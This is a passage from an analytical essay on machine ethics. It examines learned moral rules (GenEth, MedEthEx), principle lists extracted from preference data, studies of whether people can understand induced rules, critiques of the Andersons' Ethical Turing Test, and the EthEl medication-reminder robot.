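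Two models applying the original principles agreed on relevance 82.8% of the time and on the choice of reply 72.2% of the time. Refinement hardly changed this: they agreed on relevance 80.9% of the time and on the reply 73.0% of the time. (The paper's list of contributions gives the 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed results give it for the refined ones.) When the same model applied the same principles again, it chose the same reply 80.5% of the time.

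A single model contradicts itself on nearly one vote in five, even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Two different models disagree on a little more than one in four. Most of the disagreement between models may therefore come from each model's own inconsistency, although Clifford and colleagues emphasise differences in how the models interpret the text.

The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. Among the other five, average agreement on the original principles is about 75%, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o reach 79.9%, almost as high as one model's agreement with itself. Stronger models might largely close this gap, but they would still need to become more consistent with themselves before anyone could say that a principle has a fixed meaning for them.

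Findeis and colleagues had already found that a constitution may not transfer well from one model to another. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed AlpacaEval choices. Models from Anthropic's Claude family used such a constitution more successfully, though with some loss in performance. Following principles that go against a model's training is probably an unusually hard test, but a moral principle that matters will sometimes have to go against that training.

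The principles also depend on which model writes them. On PRISM, which includes many conversations about controversial topics, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions with almost the same accuracy on new pairs, 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's first few principles include expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's include giving practical cashflow advice and not mentioning previous recipe failures. Someone who read only DeepSeek's list would get a very different idea of what the same people valued than someone who read only GPT-4o-mini's.

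### Why a list is not yet a rule

MedEthEx's four training cases make it easier to see what a list of principles leaves out. Suppose a constitution for refused treatment has three principles: choose the action that prevents harm, choose the action that improves the patient's life, and choose the action that respects the patient's decision. Their votes would be:

| Case | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
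|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, religious refusal | try again | try again | accept | accept |
| Chemotherapy, denial | try again | try again | accept | try again |
| Virus symptoms, false rumour | not relevant | try again | accept | accept |
| Facial surgery, depression | not relevant | try again | accept | try again |

The first two cases have identical votes and opposite verdicts, and so do the last two. An executor that receives only the votes and always gives an answer must therefore get exactly two of the four cases wrong, whether it counts the votes, ranks the principles or uses a tree.

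A language model that reads the patients' stories could get all four right. It might notice that one man has held his religious beliefs for years and another can't face having cancer. But that difference isn't in the list, so the model would be adding the part of the rule that decides the case.

MedEthEx's clauses do contain the difference, as minimum scores. They also specify how to combine the considerations, because satisfying any one clause is enough. Two people who enter the same scores get the same advice. If the clauses favour both actions or neither, as in GenEth's case of the parked car, both people find the same gap and can fix it.

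One could write a clause in ordinary English, for instance "try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm", because the advantage comes from stating a sufficient condition, including degrees, rather than from logical notation. ICAI+ moves a little in this direction by adding exceptions to its principles, but a list of principles with exceptions still doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict.

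Clauses only fix how the executor applies a principle. An annotator must still decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous. In MedEthEx the health worker does this, and the physicians who tagged the ValuePrism dilemmas often disagreed about such judgments. Human annotators are not obviously more consistent than language models here, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

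Clauses are also a poor format for rules that depend on counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree that reproduces a majority vote among an odd number *d* of principles needs at least 2 to the power of (*d* − 1)/2 endpoints, which is 32,768 for 31 principles. A tree for a priority vote needs only 2*d* + 1, or 63.

A majority vote is even harder to write as clauses. If all 31 principles always apply, a reply wins when any 16 of them favour it. Each set of 16 needs its own clause, so a rule that can be stated in one sentence takes about 300 million clauses. The Andersons' format works well when a few strong considerations settle most cases, as in their dilemmas, but badly when many weak ones add up.

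### Preferences are not moral verdicts

The chatbot users, crowdworkers and paid annotators behind these datasets mostly chose the reply they liked better. Many of the resulting principles are about length, tone and bullet points, which is to be expected because the replies often differ in little else.

The choices that do have moral content can be ones that few ethicists would endorse. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Movva and colleagues found that refusing a user's request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many pairs with a refusal, one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other was unsafe. A constitution that accurately described these choices would instruct a chatbot to comply with such requests.

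Readable features at least make it possible to correct such problems. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the choices that went against refusals, then retrained a model that scores replies. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its results on other questions hardly changed.

Other features look like moral views but probably aren't. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Someone who read the feature as a principle would conclude that people object to replies about the environment even when the user asked about it.

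Asking people for their reasons should reduce such misreadings. Bell and colleagues do this in Grounded Constitutional AI. For half of the principles, a language model rewrites the explanations in HelpSteer2 as general principles, which the program then clusters and tests. The other half come from a survey in PRISM, where people described in their own words how AI should behave. There are no choices to test these against, so the program favours principles that summarise a cluster of very similar answers.

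The survey picks up principles that preference data can miss. If a chatbot has already learned to avoid dangerous replies, people rarely have to choose between a safe reply and a dangerous one, so their choices hardly reflect the principle behind that training. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the survey answers but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations.

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people a constitution of this kind and one from ICAI, each with ten principles. For their own use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the ICAI one. On moral grounding, 43 preferred the new one and 2 the ICAI one, with 6 ties. The new constitution used both the explanations and the survey, while the ICAI one used neither. The participants who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness all preferred the new constitution, and these themes are more common in the survey, so the explanations may have contributed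 little.

When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The only significant difference was that the principles from ICAI scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. They also present the resulting constitution as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify, which seems wise.

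This is probably the closest anyone has come to inducing principles from moral judgments with these methods, but the judges were annotators and survey respondents. Nobody seems to have published a version that starts from the verdicts of ethicists or clinicians.

Such a study would have to solve the problem that Findeis and colleagues met on AlpacaEval. A language model trained on a good deal of medical ethics would probably accept the antibiotic patient's refusal without any principles, so high agreement with the ethicists would not show that the extracted principles were good. The researchers could reverse the verdicts, as Findeis and colleagues did, and test whether the model can follow principles extracted from the reversed verdicts. They could also compare the model's agreement with and without the principles. A fixed rule could combine the votes, though the votes would still come from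 a language model.

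## Whether reviewers can understand the rule

An ethics committee can review a rule from MedEthEx or GenEth as a few lines of text, unlike METHAD's weights or a chatbot's training. For the review to be worth much, the committee's members must be able to apply the rule to new cases and notice when its recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can apply learned rules, but with family trees, games and circuits instead of moral cases. There is much less evidence on whether people notice a rule's mistakes.

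### Michie's criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, set three standards for a learning program:

- **weak**: its predictions improve as it gets more data
- **strong**: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form
- **ultra-strong**: it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who have only studied the same data

GenEth arguably meets the strong criterion, because its driving rule is symbolic and improved between the fourth and sixth cases. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it would have to produce a rule that helps people judge new driving cases better than they would after studying the six training cases.

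In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues made this testable by defining a rule's comprehensibility for a group of people as the group's average accuracy in classifying new examples after studying the rule briefly, when they can no longer see it. They took the idea from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about what it states or implies.

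Their first experiment used four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming. Each relation appeared under the meaningless name "p", and the students answered seven questions about it, such as whether p holds between two given people. They also had to give p a sensible name.

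| Relation | Named it correctly | Their score out of 7 | Named it incorrectly | Their score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 46 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 23 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 18 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 39 | 3.1 |

Students who understood what the rule meant applied it better. But the 46 who misnamed "grandfather" still averaged 5.2, so most of them must have got most answers right. People can therefore apply a rule fairly well even if they are wrong about what it means. Ancestor was the hardest relation. Its rule is short but refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so a rule's length is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. The Andersons' clauses never refer to themselves, which should make them easier to apply.

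The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem. Participants could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply the rule that an ILP program had learned from those examples.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct rule can also make people worse at a task. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands. An ILP program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into explanations with text and pictures. In the main comparison, 29 people saw the explanations during training, and 29 others practised on similar positions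 without them. Both groups took a test before and after training.

The group with explanations did better afterwards on positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028). The rule for these positions is to make a move that gives you two lines needing only one more territory each and leaves your opponent none. The explanations made people worse at positions that could be won in three moves (p = 0.005) and made no difference for wins in one move.

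Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule harms people if it is too complex for them to learn, because they pick up only part of it. A rule doesn't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, as it does for a win in one move. The rule for three moves had seven clauses when written out in full, and they estimated their participants could manage two to four.

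This seems plausible, but they estimated the limit from the same experiment they used it to explain. They also analysed only people with middling scores on the first test. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect.

The driving rule has five clauses, and the MedEthEx rule has four. Their length doesn't put them beyond a reviewer's understanding, because she can keep the text in front of her and read one clause at a time. But to see how the clauses work together, she has to consider several at once, and a limit on how many she can hold in mind would matter there.

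The experiment also found that people could rarely explain their moves. Another 30 participants described the strategy behind some of their moves. For wins in two moves, only 3 of 70 descriptions were good. Thirty of the other 67 accompanied a correct move, though some of those moves may have been lucky.

The order of teaching can matter too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), novices learned a sorting method better when they first studied the simpler task of merging two sorted lists. A committee might likewise understand a rule better if it started with the clauses that have a single condition.

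### When a language model writes the explanation

Few ethicists want to read inequalities, so GenEth also displays its clauses in English. A developer today might ask a language model for a fuller explanation. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested this approach on a strategy for finding the faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best first test comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. An ILP system learned the strategy as a logic program. Two language models trained on code described the program, and a third turned their descriptions into an explanation for laypeople.

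The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the language model's explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then solved problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching a sorted list.

The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three areas. Language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the templates people had written for earlier experiments, including the Island Game. Those templates had helped people in some tasks, but the new explanations did not. The judges' ratings were also a poor guide to correctness. For one task, other highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, so the researchers had to pass over them.

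The experts' short explanations did help one subgroup on the circuit problems. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, those who read the explanations did better than those who only practised and those who read the generated text. Ai and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and 56 people divided among three groups is a small sample. Newer language models might write better explanations. Even so, a language model's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it will help a hospital committee understand the rule.

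### Shorter rules are not always more convincing

GenEth looks for the most general rule that fits its cases, which usually means few conditions per clause. Short rules are often easier to apply, but they can still be absurd. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. They therefore distinguish whether a rule is comprehensible (people can apply it), justifiable (it fits what they already know) and plausible (they are likely to accept it).

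They tested plausibility by showing people pairs of rules, typically a short one and a longer one of about the same quality. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Across 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs, people tended to prefer the longer rules for cities and mushrooms. For the other two topics, length made no significant difference.

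One possible reason is that people misread "and" as covering anything that meets either condition, as in "he invited friends and colleagues", where a guest needn't be both. When participants first had to pass questions about the logical meaning of "and", the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Such misreadings would matter for the driving rule, because its last clause joins four conditions with "and".

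Experts may also dislike short rules for leaving out things they know to be relevant. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which doctors rejected learned rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every factor. Fürnkranz and colleagues also distinguish rules that tell things apart from rules that describe them. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants, but it leaves out most of what people know about them. GenEth's clauses are of the first kind because each contains only what the program needed to separate right actions from wrong ones in its cases.

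In another of their experiments, people saw how often each rule was correct and how many examples it applied to. They preferred rules that were correct more often, but the number of examples had no significant effect. A reader of MedEthEx's clauses could easily make the mistake of overlooking the number of examples too, because each clause is right about every training case it covers but covers only one.

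### Reading the driving rule literally

Anyone could find a serious defect in the final driving rule by reading it, but its developers present the rule in a way that makes the defect easy to miss. In the last of the six training cases, the driver is about to hit a person and can't change lanes. Suppose instead that the next lane is free and the car could take control and swerve into it.

Scored like the original case, swerving is better for preventing harm and worse for staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The differentials are:

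| Comparison | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm prevention | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving over staying | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 (harm prevention at least 1) |
| Staying over swerving | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 (lane at least 1) |

Read literally, clause 1 makes it ethically preferable to stay in lane and hit the person, while clause 3 makes it preferable to swerve. Clause 1 has no limit on harm, so it still covers staying in lane even if harm prevention is at −4, the lowest value on the scale.

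Anderson and Anderson do have a convention that avoids the contradiction. GenEth's starting rule returns "true" for every pair of actions, whichever action comes first, and they take this to mean that all actions are equally preferable. By the same convention, swerving and staying in lane are tied. This removes the logical problem but hardly the moral one, because the rule now treats crossing a lane marking as just as bad as hitting a pedestrian. They also define the rule as returning "true" if the first action is preferable to the second, and most readers would not take that to include ties.

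The paper's informal summary of the rule is that staying in lane is important, that collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and that speeding should be prevented unless it might be an attempt to save a life. This is reasonable, but "important" leaves open whether lane keeping matters more than a person's safety, while clause 1 makes lane keeping enough on its own. The summary also leaves out the driver's autonomy, although clause 5 normally leaves a competent driver in charge.

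GenEth's interface has a similar problem because it shows the English version one clause at a time, in separate tabs. "Prefer the action that is better for staying in lane" looks reasonable on its own tab because a reader naturally adds "other things being equal". She sees the conflict only when she compares it with the clause about harm.

### The same problem in MedEthEx

MedEthEx's clauses 3 and 4 can support opposite actions when one action avoids more harm and the other provides more benefit. This never happens in its 18 cases because Anderson and colleagues scored only the harm from going without treatment, although real treatments often cause harm too.

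Suppose the surgery for the patient with the facial growth would probably cause him some lasting pain, instead of being "simple and safe", and he still refuses out of depression. Accepting his refusal would then prevent some harm, give up a large benefit and follow his wishes, so it scores +1, −2 and +1. Trying again scores −1, +2 and −1. The differentials for accepting are (2, −4, 2), which satisfy clause 3 because accepting is better on nonmaleficence. The differentials for trying again are (−2, 4, −2), which satisfy clause 4 because the benefit is large, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other.

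The English version of the rule doesn't show this either. It clearly recommends trying again, because the patient is depressed and would lose a large benefit. If a committee approved the English version and a hospital installed the clauses, they would have different rules.

Even more oddly, an action outside the 18 cases can satisfy clause 2 while being worse than the alternative on all three duties, because the clause's minimums are −1, −3 and −1. This can't happen in the original dilemma, where harm and benefit differentials are always even numbers and one action is always better for autonomy, but the clause includes neither condition.

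### Finding conflicts between clauses

A reviewer can check for such conflicts without inventing example cases. If one action leads another by 2 on a duty, the second action's lead is -2. Two clauses can therefore support opposite actions if, for every duty, the minimum leads they require add up to zero or less.

The minimums for MedEthEx's clauses 3 and 4 add up to 1 − 4 = −3 for nonmaleficence, −4 + 3 = −1 for beneficence, and −2 − 2 = −4 for autonomy. None of these sums is positive, so the clauses can conflict. Clauses 1 and 3 can't, because their autonomy minimums add up to 3 − 2 = 1. Three of the six pairs of clauses can conflict, but only in cases outside the 18.

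In the driving rule, all ten pairs can conflict. Four of these conflicts arise only if the actions differ by exactly one point on some duty, but the other six can arise more easily. These six include lane keeping against preventing a collision, and preventing a collision against preventing harm. ILP's consistency requirement doesn't prevent these conflicts, because it applies only to the training cases.

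Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted driving system might do, or all the ways its behaviours might interact. They reply that more cases would probably refine the rule, which is correct for the pedestrian case. If an ethicist enters that case with the verdict "swerve", the reverse comparison becomes a negative case, and clause 1 must exclude it while still covering the driver who weaves in and out of his lane. The only way to do both is to add a minimum of −1 for harm prevention, after which lane keeping no longer justifies hitting anyone.

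One more case would also settle the verdict for the surgery patient, whichever one the ethicists chose. The program could raise a minimum in clause 3 if they said "try again", or one in clause 4 if they said "accept".

But someone has to think of the case first. The check on pairs of clauses would be a useful addition to GenEth's help system. The informal summary doesn't help here because it would fit the faulty and repaired rules equally well, since in both, staying in lane is important and harm should be avoided.

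The format of the rule may also matter. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues that compared several formats for the same kind of decision rule. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes. MedEthEx's 18 verdicts fit in a small table, and an ethicist could check each one. The driving dilemma has 3,645 possible combinations of differentials, even if taking control always reduces the driver's autonomy by the same amount. Reviewers won't check them all, so they need a way to find the few dozen that matter.

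### What nobody has tested

No published study seems to have examined whether ethicists or clinicians can understand an induced moral rule. Anderson and Anderson asked the five ethicists in GenEth's test only to judge dilemmas, not to read the rule, predict its answers or criticise it.

Such a study could follow the earlier experiments. One group of clinicians would study MedEthEx's clauses, another their English translation, and a third only the four training cases. All would then judge new refusals of treatment. The third group might do as well as the others, since the four cases are vivid and clinicians already know a lot about refusals. In that case, the rule would not meet the ultra-strong criterion, even if it is easy to read.

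Muggleton and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility would need a change, though, because it counts an answer as correct if the answer agrees with the rule. That works for grandparents, where the rule is right. But a reviewer who studied the driving rule and concluded that staying in lane is at least as good as swerving would be marked correct, and one who objected would be marked wrong.

The study should therefore score the two abilities separately. Participants would first predict what the rule recommends in new cases, then say which recommendations they think are wrong. Some cases would come from known conflicts, like the pedestrian with a free lane beside the car. The clinicians would also need to see the rule in the form a real committee would get, because a committee that reads only the summary is unlikely to find errors in the clauses.

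## Testing the rule against ethicists

GenEth's rules fit their training cases by construction, so testing them requires other cases. Anderson and Anderson call the verdicts on untested cases provisional because some of the minimums in a clause may still be too low.

To check the rules, the Andersons compared them with ethicists' answers in what they call an Ethical Turing Test.

### The test and its result

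In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. Fifty years later Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered moral versions of this test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. In the simplest, a judge discusses morality with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it more often than chance. In another, the judge compares descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without knowing who did what. But a machine could fail that version by consistently behaving better than people, so they also described a comparative test, which the machine passes if the judge doesn't find it less moral than the person.

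Anderson and Anderson cite this work as their inspiration but drop the guessing game. An ethicist and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. They don't say what number would be significant.

Anderson and Anderson's 2014 test had 28 multiple-choice questions on four dilemmas for which GenEth had learned a rule: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 of these (88%) matched the program's. One ethicist matched it on all 28 questions, two on 25, one on 24 and one on 21. In every dilemma, most of the ethicists agreed with the program. Anderson and Anderson call the result promising and take the majorities as a sign of consensus.

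### What the 88% includes

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. The driving part, for example, had GenEth's six training cases, in the order it learned them, and two new ones. On a training case the program only returns the verdict it was given, so a match shows that the ethicist accepts that verdict. A program that stored the verdicts in a table would do equally well on these cases.

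That leaves 11 questions that test whether the rules carry over to new cases. Anderson and Anderson shade each disagreement in a chart but don't give a separate total of disagreements for these questions.

The project's own ethicist had the perfect score. Anderson and Anderson say this was to be expected on the training cases and is reassuring on the new ones. It suggests that the rules can predict the verdicts of the ethicist who helped train the program, though that ethicist presumably knew the rules. The program matched 95 of the other ethicists' 112 answers, or 85%.

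The project's ethicist and the program gave identical answers, so the other four ethicists also agreed with that ethicist 85% of the time. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a similar point about MedEthEx, which needs one definite answer per training case and can't learn from two trainers who disagree, so it can only approximate what its own trainer would advise.

The majorities depend on the same person. The 17 dissenting answers were spread over 11 dilemmas, with never more than two in any of them, so five dilemmas had one dissenter and six had two:

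| Dilemmas | Split among all five ethicists | Split without the project's ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

Among the four independent ethicists, six of the 28 dilemmas were ties.

The same totals put the missing figure for new questions between 61% and 100%. The four independent ethicists matched the program on 27 of 44 answers if all their dissent was about new questions, and on all 44 if it was all about training cases. The 61% is probably too low, but any higher figure means that at least one ethicist dissented from a training verdict, which was supposed to reflect a consensus.

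METHAD's developers did separate the two kinds of case, and agreement dropped from 92% on the cases used to train the network to 75% on new ones. A single average weighted in GenEth's proportions would be 85% and would hide the drop.

### How new were the new questions?

In one of the two new driving questions, a driver brakes for a bale of hay, as in the fourth training case, but no car is close behind. Presumably braking is safe, so taking control would affect only the driver's autonomy. The differentials are then (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), the same as in the first training case, so the program treats the two cases as identical.

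The other question is about a driver slightly over the speed limit. The published rule returns "take control", but only because the speed minimum in its fifth clause is stricter than the six training cases required. With the minimum those cases required, the two actions would have tied. The strictness may just reflect how the program raises its bounds, but it settles one of the two new questions. The result would be more convincing if the developers had said they fixed the rule before anyone wrote the test.

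### Chance, baselines and other ethicists

The majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on all 11 new questions. Assuming that each question had two options, as GenEth's dilemmas do, guessing would produce that result about once in 2,000 attempts. So the rules probably carry over to new cases to some extent. But 11 questions is a small sample, and a rule that matched the majority on only 85% of such cases would still match it on all 11 about one time in six.

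The table of stored verdicts is a fairer baseline than a coin flip. If it returned the right verdict on the 17 training cases and guessed on the rest, it would match the four independent ethicists between 65% and 80% of the time on average, depending on which questions they disagreed about. If it used the verdict from the most similar training case instead of guessing, it would do better, perhaps as well as the rules.

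The paper also omits how often the ethicists agreed with each other, but this can be calculated from the splits. On average, a pair of the four independent ethicists gave the same answer 77% of the time, so they agreed with the program more often than with one another. This is bound to happen when a program always takes the majority's side or one side of a tie. The highest possible score with these four ethicists was 95 out of 112.

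Since each of the six ties can go either way, 64 different sets of answers would have reached that maximum. The four ethicists' answers therefore can't distinguish GenEth's rules from rules that give the opposite advice in those six dilemmas. This is a limitation of the test more than a fault in the rules, and fixing it would take more judges.

### Rewording the questions

Anderson and Anderson expect a better result if they reword the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". The program already had the highest score that these five ethicists' answers allowed, so rewording could raise the score only if it changed their answers.

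There is a reasonable argument for trying it. The ethicists read a story, while the program gets a row of scores. An ethicist who wants the car to stop a driver who is speeding to hospital may be thinking of pedestrians, whereas the scores represent leaving the driver in charge as preventing harm. If she were told in the question that slowing down would endanger the passenger and that the road was empty, she would be judging the same case as the program. Any remaining disagreement would be about how to balance the duties.

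But a question worded like this gives the ethicist the project's own view of which features matter and how much. Much of the moral judgment in these systems goes into the scores, and the reworded test would no longer check that judgment. This kind of highlighting can affect results, as Kilov and colleagues found when language models outperformed laypeople on stories that highlighted the relevant features but lost that advantage on stories that didn't.

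The team would do better to write a plain and a highlighted version of every question in advance and give them to different ethicists. If agreement is much higher on the highlighted version, the clauses are fine and the scores are the problem. Rewording only the questions that drew dissent would also be a mistake, because the team could keep adjusting them until the dissent went away.

### The case against moral Turing tests

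In 2016 Arnold and Scheutz argued against using moral Turing tests to evaluate autonomous systems. They objected that such tests rest on imitation, so a machine could pass by deception or with inadequate reasoning. Judging machines by their resemblance to people might also mean accepting worse moral performance than the machines are capable of. They proposed verifying systems instead, by designing transparent and accountable reasoning so that people can reliably predict how a system will behave.

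The worry about deception has little bearing on the Andersons' test, because a rule that picks one of two actions can't win people over with its manner. The worry about reasoning fully applies. Most of the ethicists agreed with the driving rule on each of the eight driving questions, although one of its clauses makes staying in lane preferable to swerving around a pedestrian. None of the questions described a car that could avoid a pedestrian by moving into a free lane.

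The third objection also has some force. The Andersons count only matches with the ethicists' answers, so a program that gave better answers than the ethicists would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

Verification suits clauses well, since checking pairs of them for conflicts reveals the pedestrian problem without consulting an ethicist. But deciding whether the conflict matters and which clause should give way takes moral judgment, so verification can't entirely replace ethicists' verdicts. The moral Turing test also still has defenders, including Bohn, who argues for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply on the subject in 2025.

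### Chatbots do well too

Language models have since passed similar tests. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better in almost every respect, including virtuousness and trustworthiness, which is enough to pass the comparative test, at least against ordinary people.

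*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a later study in which participants judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of both a representative American sample and an expert ethicist. Both models are now old.

High ratings are weaker evidence than matching an ethicist's verdict, because raters also respond to how well an answer reads. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". GPT-4 got one of Appiah's replies as an example to imitate. Raters scored each piece of advice for usefulness or chose the more useful of two, but useful advice isn't always right.

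Laypeople may not check the reasons very closely either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment on the dilemma of sacrificing one life to save five, in which the advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument.

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that language models' moral reasoning is "way better" than an average person's. Results with less highlighted stories suggest that this depends a good deal on how the case is presented.

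The Andersons' multiple-choice format avoids the problem of eloquence, but a chatbot could easily take the same test. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* describes giving an AI program a case in which a patient refuses a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds, the program explained which principles were in conflict and gave the arguments for and against each. It recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was capable of making decisions. MedEthEx handles this type of dilemma, and most bioethicists would probably find the answer acceptable, though MedEthEx would need to be told whether the decision was *fully* autonomous.

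Nobody seems to have published a language model's answers to GenEth's 28 questions. A current model would probably match most of the majorities, particularly on the medical cases. If so, passing the test shows that a system's answers are mostly acceptable, but the argument for preferring clauses to an opaque model has to rest on something the test doesn't measure.

### A harder test

A better test would fix the rule and the scales first, then have people outside the project write the questions. They could use existing material. *MOREBENCH* took some of its scenarios from the ethics literature, debate cases and news repositories, and added factors to others to make them harder to decide. A question should count as new only if its differentials don't appear in the training set.

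The judges should have had no part in the project and should come from different countries and schools of thought. Each would see the questions in a different order, without the program's answers, and could answer that neither action is better. If they later comment on the program's answers, nobody should tell them where the answers came from, since *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* names disclosure as a factor in trust.

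With perhaps twenty judges, one can compare the rule with a typical ethicist by checking how often the rule and each ethicist agree with the majority of the other nineteen. The table of stored verdicts and a language model should answer the same questions.

Asking ethicists for more than a verdict would also help. Kilov and colleagues grade five skills separately: spotting the morally relevant features, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing what further information would help. If ethicists did the first two for each case, researchers could trace a mismatch with the program to the scores or to the clauses.

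Finally, some of the questions should try to break the rule. This is where readable clauses are a real help, because a tester can work out from them which cases are likely to cause trouble. An opaque model has to be probed by trial and error. The rules that the Andersons published suggest these, among others:

| Case | What the published rule returns | What the verdict would test |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is about to hit a person, and the next lane is free | staying in lane and swerving are each preferable to the other | whether lane keeping needs a limit on harm |
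| The driver is about to scrape an empty parked car | taking control and leaving him in charge are each preferable to the other | whether the default clause needs a limit on collisions |
| A patient refuses an injection out of panic, with some harm and no other benefit at stake | try again | whether harm counts for more than benefit |
| A depressed patient refuses facial surgery that would cause lasting pain | accepting and trying again are each preferable to the other | how to balance harm against benefit when they conflict |
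| After a reminder, a patient refuses a life-saving drug out of long-standing religious conviction | notify the overseer | whether the reminder rule needs a second grade of autonomy |

The panicking patient is especially useful because it is the only case in that dilemma that distinguishes MedEthEx's rule from a rule that weighs harm and benefit equally.

The testers should also set the pass mark beforehand, and it shouldn't depend on the average score alone. A driving rule that gives sensible advice about speeding and lane changes on 27 questions but allows the car to hit a pedestrian on the 28th would score 96%. One mistake of that kind should be enough to fail the rule.

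## Running the rule in a machine

The ethicists in the Andersons' test answered questions about situations that somebody had already described. A robot in a care home has to keep choosing what to do, usually with nobody there to describe the situation or enter scores for it. Anderson and Anderson propose that it repeat four steps:

1. It uses its sensors and any information that staff have entered to score each possible action on every duty.
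2. It sorts the actions, using the learned rule to compare two at a time.
3. It carries out the action at the top of the list.
4. When the scores change, it sorts the list again.

The rule therefore forbids bad actions and also ranks options such as charging the battery, fetching a book and calling a nurse. The robot might help someone because helping has just moved to the top of the ranking.

### EthEl's medication reminders

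EthEl applies this idea to medication reminders. It can remind the patient, accept that he hasn't taken the drug, or notify an overseer. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes putting EthEl's rule into Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can find the patient, bring him the drug, talk to him and email the overseer.

The overseer, usually a doctor, enters five things in advance:

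- when the patient should take the drug
- the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good that the drug could do
- how many hours it would take for that benefit to be lost

The robot uses these entries to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy, and it updates the results as time passes. It reminds the patient once the rule ranks reminding above not reminding. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, because notifying too soon would violate the patient's autonomy.

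The article doesn't give a formula, but suppose harm rises evenly over time. If missing a drug does considerable harm (a score of 2) after eight hours, the score reaches 1, or "some harm", after four. Under EthEl's rule, the robot challenges a refusal when accepting it would mean some harm, so it would email the doctor after about four hours. If the drug only makes the patient slightly more comfortable, the score never gets high enough, and the patient can refuse it indefinitely.

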